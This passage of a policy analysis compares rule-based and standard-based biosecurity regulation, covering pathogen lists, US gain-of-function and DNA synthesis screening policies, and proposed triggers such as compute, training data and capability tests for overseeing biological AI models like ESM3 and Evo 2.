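Here a is the score on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance. In the baseline version, the top five criteria have a weight of 3, the next four a weight of 2 and the last six a weight of 1, so a pathogen can score at most 290. A drop from 10 to 0 on fatality rate lowers the total by 30 points, while the same drop on danger to vulnerable groups lowers it by 10.

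The experts agreed less than these weights suggest. Ten of the 13 ranked fatality rate first, but its average rank was 2.8, so the other three must have ranked it about ninth on average. Pillai and colleagues therefore varied the weights over thousands of combinations. Their results matched the existing list well, and they thought a numerical cut-off was plausible. But some pathogens would score close to any cut-off, and for those, a small disagreement about one score could decide whether laboratories across the country have to register.

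So officials apply a standard and laboratories receive a rule, which is roughly the division of labour in Kaplow's model.

### Canada and the World Health Organization

Canada also begins with lists. The schedules of its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (2009) sort pathogens into Risk Groups 2, 3 and 4, and a laboratory that works with them generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. But the Act also covers an unlisted pathogen if it fits the statutory description of one of the groups. Risk Group 3, for example, consists of pathogens that pose a high risk to individuals and a low risk to public health. The schedules are therefore enough to establish that the Act applies to a listed pathogen, but a laboratory with an unlisted one has to assess how dangerous it is before it can tell whether the Act applies.

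The duties also mix rules and standards. Anyone who knowingly works with these pathogens must take "all reasonable precautions" to protect the public, which is nearly a pure standard. The agency's technical requirements specify some of those precautions as physical features for each containment level, and call for local risk assessments to settle much of the rest. Canada also keeps a separate, closed list of security-sensitive agents. Anyone who enters an area where a laboratory handles them needs a security clearance or an escort who has one. For this small group of agents, both the trigger and the clearance requirement are rules.

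The World Health Organization (WHO) has moved further from lists. Earlier editions of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* sorted organisms into four risk groups, and many laboratories chose their containment level from the group alone. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) notes that the fourth edition (2020) puts risk assessment ahead of classification. A laboratory chooses its precautions based on the organism, the procedure, the equipment and the competence of its staff. Two laboratories with the same bacterium could choose different precautions if one tests killed samples and the other grows large live cultures.

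Even the WHO manual contains rules. It sets core requirements for nearly all laboratory work, heightened measures for riskier work, and maximum containment for a very small share of work. One core requirement is a ban on storing food or drink in the laboratory, which nobody needs a risk assessment to apply. The manual is guidance, so it binds a laboratory only where a government or an employer adopts it. It also gives laboratories more work, since a small hospital that could once look up a risk group now has to assess the risk itself and may have nobody trained to do it.

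### What a list of species misses

Millett and colleagues, who include the head of biosecurity at a company that sells synthetic DNA, think governments rely too heavily on lists of species. They argue that such lists use an organism's name as a proxy for what it can do, and they give examples where this proxy overstates the danger and others where it understates it.

Millett and colleagues' clearest case is *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium most of whose strains are of no concern to biosecurity officials. In 2010 researchers identified a strain that causes a disease like anthrax and carries two plasmids, small loops of DNA, similar to those that make the anthrax bacterium dangerous. US officials did not add it to the select agent list until 2016, so for six years a laboratory could keep the strain without registering, although a laboratory with ordinary anthrax could not. The law already required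 a review of the list every two years, so scheduled reviews were evidently not enough. Many other countries' lists still omitted the strain when Millett and colleagues wrote. Canada's clause on unlisted pathogens would in principle cover such an organism as soon as somebody recognised what it could do.

Chimeric viruses pose a different problem because they have no single species to look up. Researchers assemble them from parts of several viruses, often for vaccines, gene therapy or cancer treatment. A chimera made from more than one virus family may fall outside the select agent programme even if some of its genes come from a listed virus. For chimeras within one family, the programme's guidance calls for "careful review" of their status, so a laboratory that has checked the list may still need an official's opinion. In 2021 officials added an entry for viruses that combine the COVID-19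 virus with virulence factors from the original SARS virus, but this covers only one of many possible combinations.

Millett and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey of life scientists. Of those who said their work had dual-use potential, meaning that somebody could use it to cause harm, more than two-thirds would have fallen outside the 2012 US policy on dual-use research. That policy applied only to certain kinds of experiment on listed pathogens. The figure suggests a large gap, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of the dangerous research escaped oversight, because the scientists were judging their own work and much of biology has some conceivable harmful use. A policy that covered everybody who reported dual-use potential might well have been over-inclusive.

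Lists can be over-inclusive too. Some export controls name "SARS-related coronaviruses", which could include the COVID-19 virus, so they may have restricted researchers' access to it when it was already widespread and laboratories urgently needed samples. The US Department of Commerce clarified the point for its own controls, but the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export lists, had not done so by 2023. Weakened vaccine strains raise a similar problem because they belong to the same species as their dangerous ancestors, and the select agent programme excludes them one application at a time.

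Millett and colleagues suggest replacing names with numbers from a taxonomic database. An entry that cites number 694009 would clearly include every SARS-related coronavirus, while the numbers for the original SARS virus and for MERS would clearly exclude the COVID-19 virus. In Diver's terms, this makes the list more transparent but not more congruent, because everyone would know what the entry covers but it would still cover laboratories that it shouldn't.

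The alternative is to regulate what a biological part or system does. Regulators could start with databases of worrying DNA sequences, and software that predicts function from sequence may eventually go further. But nearly 70% of the virulence factors found in disease-causing bacteria also occur in harmless ones, so a law that covered every such gene would cover a lot of harmless biology. Some dangerous traits also depend on many genes together and can't be seen in any single gene. And people can easily disagree about what a broad description of what an experiment might produce means.

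Millett and colleagues would keep lists of species for controlling whole organisms. Export officials have to know which shipments to stop, and where unauthorised possession is a crime, police and prosecutors need a narrow, specific reference to what nobody may possess. A name on a list serves these purposes well, even if it gives little information about a fragment of DNA or a newly designed protein. They advise deciding first what a regime is for and which biological functions it should control, and only then choosing between a list and some other tool.

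A list can name activities instead of species. Millett and colleagues describe iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Since 2019 its organisers have required prior approval for certain activities, including anything that notably alters the risks of antimicrobial resistance. Although this activity is on a list, a team has to use judgment to decide whether its project matches. A list works as a rule only to the extent that people can match things to it without first judging how dangerous those things are.

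### What now governs risky pathogen research in the US?

The US government has replaced its policy on dangerous pathogen research with one it calls risk-based. The previous policy, issued in May 2024, covered dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research (roughly, work that makes a biological agent more harmful) and called for new rules. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, announced the new policy on 28 July 2026 in a notice titled *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

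The policy, dated 20 July, describes "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach" (United States Government, 2026). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise contrasts the policy with frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. This description fits the 2012 policy well but the 2017 guidance, which the new policy also replaces, less well. Millett and colleagues point out that the 2017 guidance depended on whether researchers could reasonably anticipate creating or using an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whatever its species.

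Under the new policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Unlike a list of species, the list of outcomes requires a researcher to predict what her experiment will do. A footnote adds that potential medical benefits should be weighed against the consequences. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal commentary, concludes that the key terms cannot be reduced to a simple pathogen list.

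Although the definition is a standard, the duties it triggers are bright-line rules that leave little to judgment. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition, and no plan of precautions can make it eligible. If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition, the lead researcher must halt it and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The policy allows funding for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, subject to review. Research falls into this category if it could produce one of the seven outcomes, with the same serious consequences, and relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The researcher and a review body at her institution must weigh the project's risks and benefits and write a plan to ensure that it never becomes the prohibited kind. An independent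 federal body then reviews the project and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The trigger and the main duty are both standards, although the policy also sets fixed procedures. For example, the institution's body must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and must re-examine a funded project's plan at least once a year.

The policy returns to lists for research abroad. Officials are to publish lists of countries, institutions and individuals of concern, and agencies may not fund life sciences research that involves them, however harmless the experiment. Other foreign research that could reasonably threaten public health or security may receive funding after a risk-based assessment, which includes whether the institution can oversee it adequately. Although the policy describes itself as risk-based, its list-based funding ban is one of the simplest combinations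 of trigger and duty in the field.

The transition may not be over, because the suspension of May 2025 continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The policy gives them 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The select agent regulations and export controls remain in force. A federally funded laboratory that works with a listed virus must comply with the list-based programme and also assess its experiments under the new policy.

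The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy applies to a proposal to build a model-designed organism in the laboratory as it would to any other proposal. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

### Synthetic DNA

Turning a model's design into a living thing usually requires synthetic DNA. Companies make it to order, and laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that print it. The rules for these suppliers are a good test of whether a regime based on function has to be a standard, because the US government has tried several ways of defining which sequences should concern suppliers.

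Guidance from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, defined a "sequence of concern" by function, as any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism. A 2024 framework for purchases made with federal research money was to reach a similar definition in stages, starting with sequences from regulated agents. Suppliers were to check each order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, according to a summary by the Center for Health Security. Rutgers University told its researchers that from 13 October 2026 the definition would include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated agent. The framework also let suppliers exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

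Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the new definition. Suppliers would soon have to judge a sequence's biological function instead of comparing it with the sequences of regulated agents, and no authority had told them how much evidence of function was enough.

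The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, the new policy makes voluntary screening mandatory, with the change phased in over 340 days. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check who their customers are and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more.

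*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the most detailed account of whether the scope of that screening is set by list or by function. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will maintain "the list and algorithm" for identifying sequences of concern and test the screening software that suppliers use. For a supplier, then, the scope is fixed in advance, because it runs the order through verified software and sees whether the software flags it. How far the screening will look beyond known pathogens and toxins depends on what NIST puts into the list and the algorithm.

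That arrangement separates two questions that the phrase "risk-based" tends to conflate. The first is whether the law applies based on an organism's name or on what a sequence does. The second, which is Kaplow's, is whether someone decides the law's content before people act. If NIST approved a program that predicts function and made its result decisive, suppliers would have a function-based trigger that was also a rule. The program might be wrong, and it might be over-inclusive because harmless bacteria share many virulence factors, but a supplier could apply it without judging any danger for itself. NIST would make those judgments when it chose the algorithm, much as health officials do when they revise the select agent list. Suppliers would still need judgment after an order is flagged, to decide whether the customer's explanation resolves the concern.

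王 also reports criticism from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone could evade the 50-nucleotide minimum by placing shorter orders with several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers only new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The trigger is also under-inclusive because it depends on federal funding, which has nothing to do with biology. A privately funded laboratory can order the same sequence from a supplier that does no screening.

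Congress may close that gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Secretary of Commerce would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, and NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools. An unofficial summary by CongressDocket says that suppliers would screen for listed sequences of concern and that the regulations would be due within a year of enactment. NTI wants Congress to combine the bill with a similar one in the House, H.R. 10197, and to have the screening software tested against AI-designed sequences, which a list of known sequences could easily miss.

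### Trigger against duty

The table places each regime by its trigger and its most important duty. Several appear more than once because they treat different organisms or activities differently. All of them also include some fixed paperwork.

| | Main duty is a rule | Main duty is a standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger is a rule** | US research policy, listed foreign entities: no federal funding. Canada, security-sensitive agents: clearance or escort. US synthetic DNA policy, orders of 50 nucleotides or more: run verified screening software. S. 3741, if enacted: screen orders against a list. | US select agent programme: security and biosafety plans suited to the site and its risks. Canada, pathogens on the schedules: all reasonable precautions. |
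| **Trigger is a standard** | US research policy, dangerous gain-of-function research: no federal funding. | US research policy, potential dangerous gain-of-function research: weigh risks and benefits and plan precautions. US research policy, other risky foreign research: risk-based assessment. Canada, unlisted pathogens that fit a risk group: all reasonable precautions. WHO manual: precautions chosen by risk assessment. |

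The top right-hand cell contains the two main national systems for licensing or registering work with dangerous pathogens. A list leads to a standard in these systems for practical reasons. Thousands of laboratories can check whether they hold a given virus, whatever their buildings or staff. Proper handling varies with the buildings, the staff and the experiment, so a rule covering every combination would be very long. The funding ban in the bottom left-hand cell reverses the arrangement because the government has decided what should happen to dangerous gain-of-function research but can't name in advance every experiment that might qualify.

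## Can a fixed rule pick out the biological models that need oversight?

With a fixed rule, a developer can quickly determine whether to report a model, but none of the rules proposed so far reliably separates risky biological models from harmless ones. Lawmakers who want a fixed rule for reporting need a proxy for risk, and the main candidates are training compute, the type of training data, the model's score on a test, and whether the model is on an official list. These proxies can lead to different answers for the same model, as four examples show: ESM3, which designs proteins; Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and a version of Evo 2 that other researchers trained further on human viruses.

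### Training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from hardware records, or estimate it before training begins with a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the units of data it reads, such as amino acids or letters of DNA. Outsiders can make the same estimate if the developer publishes both figures.

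The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, a thousandth of the threshold for other models, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. A lower threshold for biology makes sense, because a specialised model needs less compute than a chatbot to become good at its task. NTI warns that, for the same reason, a capable design tool could fall below a threshold based only on compute, and it advises regulators to consider the amount and kind of training data as well. A few months after the order was revoked, Pannu and colleagues named two models above the threshold, ESM3 and Evo 2.

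A model's training compute can be hard to establish. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and its developer has published the weights of only the smallest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) puts the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives about the same figure for the largest. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token supports Hopkins. The smallest version would need about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations to read 771 billion tokens once, so it would take some 165 passes through the data to reach the higher figure. The largest would need only two or three. If this is right, the largest version, available only through a hosted service, is above 10²³ operations,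 and the smallest, which anyone can download, is probably well below that.

Further training causes more trouble for a fixed rule. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case involving Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. Evo's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Within weeks of the release, other scientists had trained the published weights further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, but the case showed how easily someone can change what an open model does.

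The later experiment trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 viruses. If these averaged 30,000 letters, the total was 3.3 million. Even a thousand passes through them would amount to less than 0.04% of the 9 trillion letters that Evo 2 processed in its original training. A threshold that counted only the new training would never cover such a model.

Regulators could avoid this by adding the original model's compute to the total, but then every descendant of Evo 2 would be above the threshold, including one adapted to breed better wheat.

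### Does a protein sequence count as language?

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models in two tiers. As Hopkins explains, providers of any such model must keep documentation and share information with regulators. Providers of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate it and reduce the risks. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is a standard, and it was heavily criticized as vague, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

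In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that added something closer to a rule. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the two criteria as a rebuttable presumption. A provider can rebut it by showing that a model above the threshold does only a narrow set of tasks. A model that fails the criteria can still count, "exceptionally", if it is general enough.

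The compute criterion alone would cover many models. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For biological models, deciding what "language" means is harder than applying the compute criterion.

Hopkins argues that the largest ESM3 model meets both criteria. Amino acids combine into meaningful sequences much as words do, and the guidelines don't require the language to be human. Their examples mention "natural language", but the list is not exhaustive. Evo 2 could qualify in the same way, since it generates DNA sequences.

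Qureshi and colleagues agree that the EU ought to regulate ESM3 but doubt that the guidelines allow this reading. The Commission says it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It also calls speech a type of audio and excludes models built specifically for physical systems. These points suggest that the Commission means human language, so Qureshi and colleagues' reading seems more natural. The guidelines also exclude a model that plays chess, though a record of chess moves would presumably count as language if any meaningful sequence of symbols did.

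Biological models might still qualify through the exception for unusually general ones. Hopkins points out that ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and reasons across the sequence, structure and function of proteins. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) also supports this argument, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and even the smallest ESM3 is that big. But the next recital gives text, audio, images and video as its examples, and the Act doesn't settle whether a model that only does biology can be general.

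The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does not seem to have answered the question. In May 2026, Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the Act did not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from late July, still describes a threshold of 10²³ operations plus the ability to generate language, images or audio, and does not mention biological sequences. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

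Even a favourable answer would have a limited effect. The Act presumes systemic risk only when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about ten times as many as the largest ESM3 used. Below that threshold, the developer would mainly have to provide documentation, and Mayer Brown notes that providers of open-source models are exempt from some of it. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins thinks that this exemption does not cover ESM3, which has commercial uses, but it might well cover a university's model.

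### Training data

A trigger can instead depend on a model's training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) argues for controlling access to a small part of the world's pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for sorting such data. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels but are otherwise unrelated to them.

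| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Host range, environmental stability, spread from animals to humans and evasion of diagnostic tests, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users only |
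| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more transmissible, virulent or immune-evasive than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The two upper levels, BDL-3 and BDL-4, would restrict the release of models as well as data. Researchers would use this data inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system where they run their own code and can take out only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues want these systems to bar users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. They also suggest that an environment could specify safety evaluations for developers to run before they take a model out, and safeguards to use once they deploy it. It isn't clear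 how the ban and the evaluations would fit together, but on the stricter reading nobody could publish such a model with open weights.

The levels are not yet rules, because each of the four upper definitions covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticise that phrase in older US research policies, because it left non-experts to apply a vague standard. They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective categories that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Researchers would then classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. With those details filled in, a data trigger would be a complex rule like Diver's tables for pilots.

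Some evidence suggests that training data is a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities. Leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training data noticeably worsened its performance on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses and improved after further training, which also supports the link. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes that what a model can learn from a dataset closely matches what the dataset contains. Their levels rank data on how viruses behave above plain genetic sequences, although several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If large models can infer behaviour in this way, the levels will need revision. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a broader doubt among some experts, who note that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

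The same review reports fears that restrictions would slow research and international cooperation. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial to responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so somebody would have to decide quickly whether an outbreak is significant.

Their access controls would apply only to newly created data, and many viral genomes are already public. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the article, acknowledged in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) that third parties could train models further on whatever sensitive data remains available. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, proposing a review before training begins for any model that will use data from BDL-1 upwards, whether old or new. They accept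 that data is only a proxy for capability but think using it as the trigger leaves developers with less to judge.

A developer knows what is in its own training set, but others may have to rely on what it tells them. Evo 2's developers published their training set, so anyone can inspect it. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders cannot easily evaluate a model whose data is proprietary or under state control. An inspector could demand the training records, but would still have to verify that they were complete.

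### Measured capability

A capability trigger covers a model based on what the finished model can do. Pannu and colleagues prefer this to a list of pathogens, partly because nobody can predict how a future attacker will misuse biology and partly because a list can make officials less alert to whatever it omits. They start with the experimental results that already concern overseers of laboratory research and describe what a model would have to do to produce each one. For example, an experiment that helps an animal virus infect people corresponds to a model that can design the necessary genetic changes. They would give priority to capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. In 2025, when they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the capabilities they describe, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

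A trigger such as "able to design more transmissible viruses" is still a standard, because two evaluators could choose different viruses and tasks and disagree about what counts as success. It becomes a rule only when an authority fixes both the test and the threshold in advance. For example, using invented figures, a rule might cover any model whose predictions about mutations in 20 named viral proteins reach a correlation of 0.6 with laboratory measurements. A developer could then run the test to find out whether the law covers its model.

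Pannu and colleagues want regulators to set such thresholds in advance, and they quote two earlier ones from AI companies. Anthropic's was a 25% improvement in accuracy on a set of questions about bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. OpenAI's criteria included whether a model "provides meaningfully improved assistance" to someone creating a known threat. Anthropic's threshold looks like a rule, but nobody outside the company could have applied it because Anthropic had not disclosed the questions. Regulators would face the same difficulty, because a published test of dangerous abilities might help someone build a dangerous model.

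Tests for chatbots don't transfer easily to biological models either, because a model that only reads DNA can't answer written questions. Evo 2's developers adapted ProteinGym, an existing benchmark, for their safety evaluation. However, confirming that a new viral design works requires making the virus, which could cause the very accident the test is meant to prevent. Evaluators therefore look for harmless substitutes. Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) suggest testing whether an AI-run laboratory could synthesise a benign pathogen, with a threshold based on the share of steps that AI had fully automated. This test is still a proxy, though probably a closer one than compute.

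Another weakness is that a test measures a model only as it is on the day. Evo 2 could score poorly on human viruses before release and much better after someone trained it further. An evaluator could simulate this by training a copy on viral data before testing it, but that takes extra work and creates the very model the regulator is worried about. The developer also learns the result only after paying for the training. Hanke and colleagues would therefore review a model earlier, if its developer can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or if it will use sensitive data. The first condition works for a model with one purpose, such as EVEscape, which its developers built to predict viral mutations that escape immunity. It is harder to apply to a broad model like Evo 2, and the words "reasonably expect" make it a standard rather than a fixed rule.

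Testing one model at a time can also miss what several can do together. Hopkins gives the example of one model that writes a viral genome and another that predicts how virulent it would be. A user could pass designs back and forth between them even if each model had scored below the threshold. *From capability uplift to capability governance* also recommends looking at combinations of data, models and other components, although that would make a fixed test much harder to write.

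### A list of named models

The simplest trigger for developers to apply is a list of models that need oversight. Officials assess the models, as they do select agents, and everyone else only has to read the list.

The AI Act already has a mechanism like this. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. One criterion is the model's types of input and output, and the Act gives biological sequences as an example. Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy for ESM3. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, which reopens the argument over language and generality. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a risky model directly, but this would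 take much longer.

Officials might draw up a list using an index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which scores biological tools on capabilities relevant to misuse. Hanke and colleagues cite the index for their claim that most biological models so far pose no substantial risk. A short list could therefore be enough if it included the right models. Missing one could have serious consequences, because safeguards against misuse appear to be rare. Hanke and colleagues also cite a report on more than 1,100 biological models, of which fewer than 1.5% had any.

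A list of named models will usually lag behind releases. Officials cannot assess a model that doesn't exist yet, and if the developer publishes the weights on the day it announces the model, listing it afterwards won't prevent copying. Somebody can also train a listed model a little further and upload it under a new name, and lawyers may then dispute whether it is the same model. If a listing covers all derivatives, it will include harmless ones.

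### The four models compared

The table applies the proxies to the four models. It uses the old US threshold for compute and the trigger that Hanke and colleagues proposed for data. "Unknown" means that there is no published figure to rely on or that no authority has set a pass mark.

| Model | Compute above 10²³ | Data from BDL-1 or higher | Capability | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | Largest version: yes, about 10²⁴. Open version: probably not | Not if the version left out viral proteins; otherwise unknown | Unknown. Weaker on viruses without viral proteins in training | No, though Qureshi and colleagues propose it in the EU |
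| Evo 2 | Yes, according to Pannu and colleagues; exact figure unknown | No, because developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes | Unknown. Poor on human viruses | No |
| AlphaFold | Unknown | Probably yes, at BDL-1 | Unknown. Predicts structures, not how a virus spreads | No |
| Evo 2, further trained on 110 human viruses | Only if the original's compute counts | Yes, at BDL-1 | Unknown. Better than the original at predicting immune escape | No, and an entry for Evo 2 might not cover it |

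The further-trained Evo 2 has the clearest connection to dangerous viruses. A compute threshold covers it only through its parent model, and a list would cover it only if officials knew it existed. The data trigger works best for this model, but it probably also covers AlphaFold, which was trained on a public archive of protein structures that includes viral ones. Raising the trigger to BDL-3 would exempt AlphaFold, but it would also exempt the further-trained Evo 2, because that model was trained on plain viral sequences, which belong in BDL-1.

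Combining proxies may help, but one such proposal would probably cover none of the four models. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed evaluating two groups of biological models before release. The first group would be models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large amounts of biological data. The second would be models trained with less compute but on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. The largest ESM3 used about a hundredth of the compute in that example. By the rule of thumb, a model trained on one pass through Evo 2's data would need nearly 2 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations. The further-trained version used sensitive data, but viral genomes of that kind are widely available.

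Bloomfield and colleagues might not regard this as a failure, because they thought the models of 2024 might be unable to contribute substantially to a pandemic pathogen, and they wanted to leave most research alone. Someone who considers the further-trained Evo 2 dangerous would call the same trigger badly under-inclusive. Choosing between these views requires evidence about what such models add to an attacker's abilities, and computer benchmarks provide only part of it.

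Regulators could also use a crude trigger only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Under a rule that covered any model trained with more than 10²³ operations or on BDL-1 data, the developers of AlphaFold would probably have to submit a form, and an expert could clear the model quickly. The same expert would review the further-trained Evo 2 if its developer reported it. Someone would still have to make the difficult judgment, but about far fewer models. Regulators would also need to revise the thresholds regularly, and the 2024 proposal would give them "sufficient, although not unlimited, flexibility" to change which models the law covers.

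## Should a developer's duties be written as rules or as standards?

Lawmakers can already write some of a developer's duties as rules, such as submitting a model for testing before release or reporting an incident within a fixed number of days. Nobody can yet write a good rule for how safe a biological model must be before its developer publishes it, so for now that duty has to be a standard. Either the developer or an official could then decide what the standard means for a particular model, the developer by writing its own safety plan or the official by examining the model. For biological models, who decides may matter more than how the duty is worded, because many developers are university groups that know little about biosecurity.

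### The case for starting with standards

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that governments should begin mostly with standards, which they call principles, and probably move towards rules as they learn more. They are writing about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced in use. A developer might at first have a duty to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", with little detail about how. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how it did this, and the government would urgently hire people able to judge the results.

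The proposal depends on close oversight. Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need the power to demand information and correct a company's practices, and some might work permanently in its offices. Outside evaluators would test the models and check whether the company had followed its own safety policy.

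Here the developer proposes the standard's content and the regulator accepts or corrects it, often before release, whereas in Kaplow's account a court supplies the content after the event. Settling the content before release is an advantage for open weights, which nobody can recall. But the developer has to do the first and hardest part of working out what the standard requires.

Schuett and colleagues think developers will make their models safer if the law lets them choose how. A company that must use a prescribed safety technique has little reason to look for a better one, and it may comply with the rule while ignoring its purpose. They cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. A standard is harder to game this way, but it can blur responsibility, because a company and the regulator that approved its chosen precautions can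 blame each other if those precautions fail.

### How specific should each duty be?

Schuett and colleagues choose a level of detail for each duty separately, using two sets of questions. The first set limits how specific the duty should be, and covers how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the developer's interests match the public's. If experts disagree about which precaution works, a detailed rule may require the wrong one.

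The second set concerns whether the detail should come from the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical norms, such as ISO. The answer depends on who has the expertise, who can revise the text quickly, whose interests match the law's purpose, and whether a higher body can supervise a lower one. A legislature is usually the slowest to make revisions. A technical body that works by consensus may also be slow, and industry may dominate it. In the EU, a company that follows certain officially commissioned norms is presumed to have complied with the law. This presumption works much like a safe harbour, a specified course of conduct that counts as compliance with a broader standard.

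They apply the questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. Duties to report information can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies may prefer to keep some of it secret. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities should stay general, because testing is still "more art than science". The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, extra tools or further training. Duties to screen training data should also stay general, because nobody knows all the ways a dataset might be dangerous.

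It may be possible to write a more specific data duty for developers of biological models than for developers of chatbots. Once an expert board had filled in the five levels proposed for pathogen data, a developer could use them to look up which viral measurements need special handling. Safety rules can be very detailed when people understand a hazard well. For example, Schuett and colleagues mention the US biosafety manual, whose safety levels specify even where to place a sink for washing hands. But that manual draws on decades of experience with laboratory infections, and nobody has comparable experience of releasing models.

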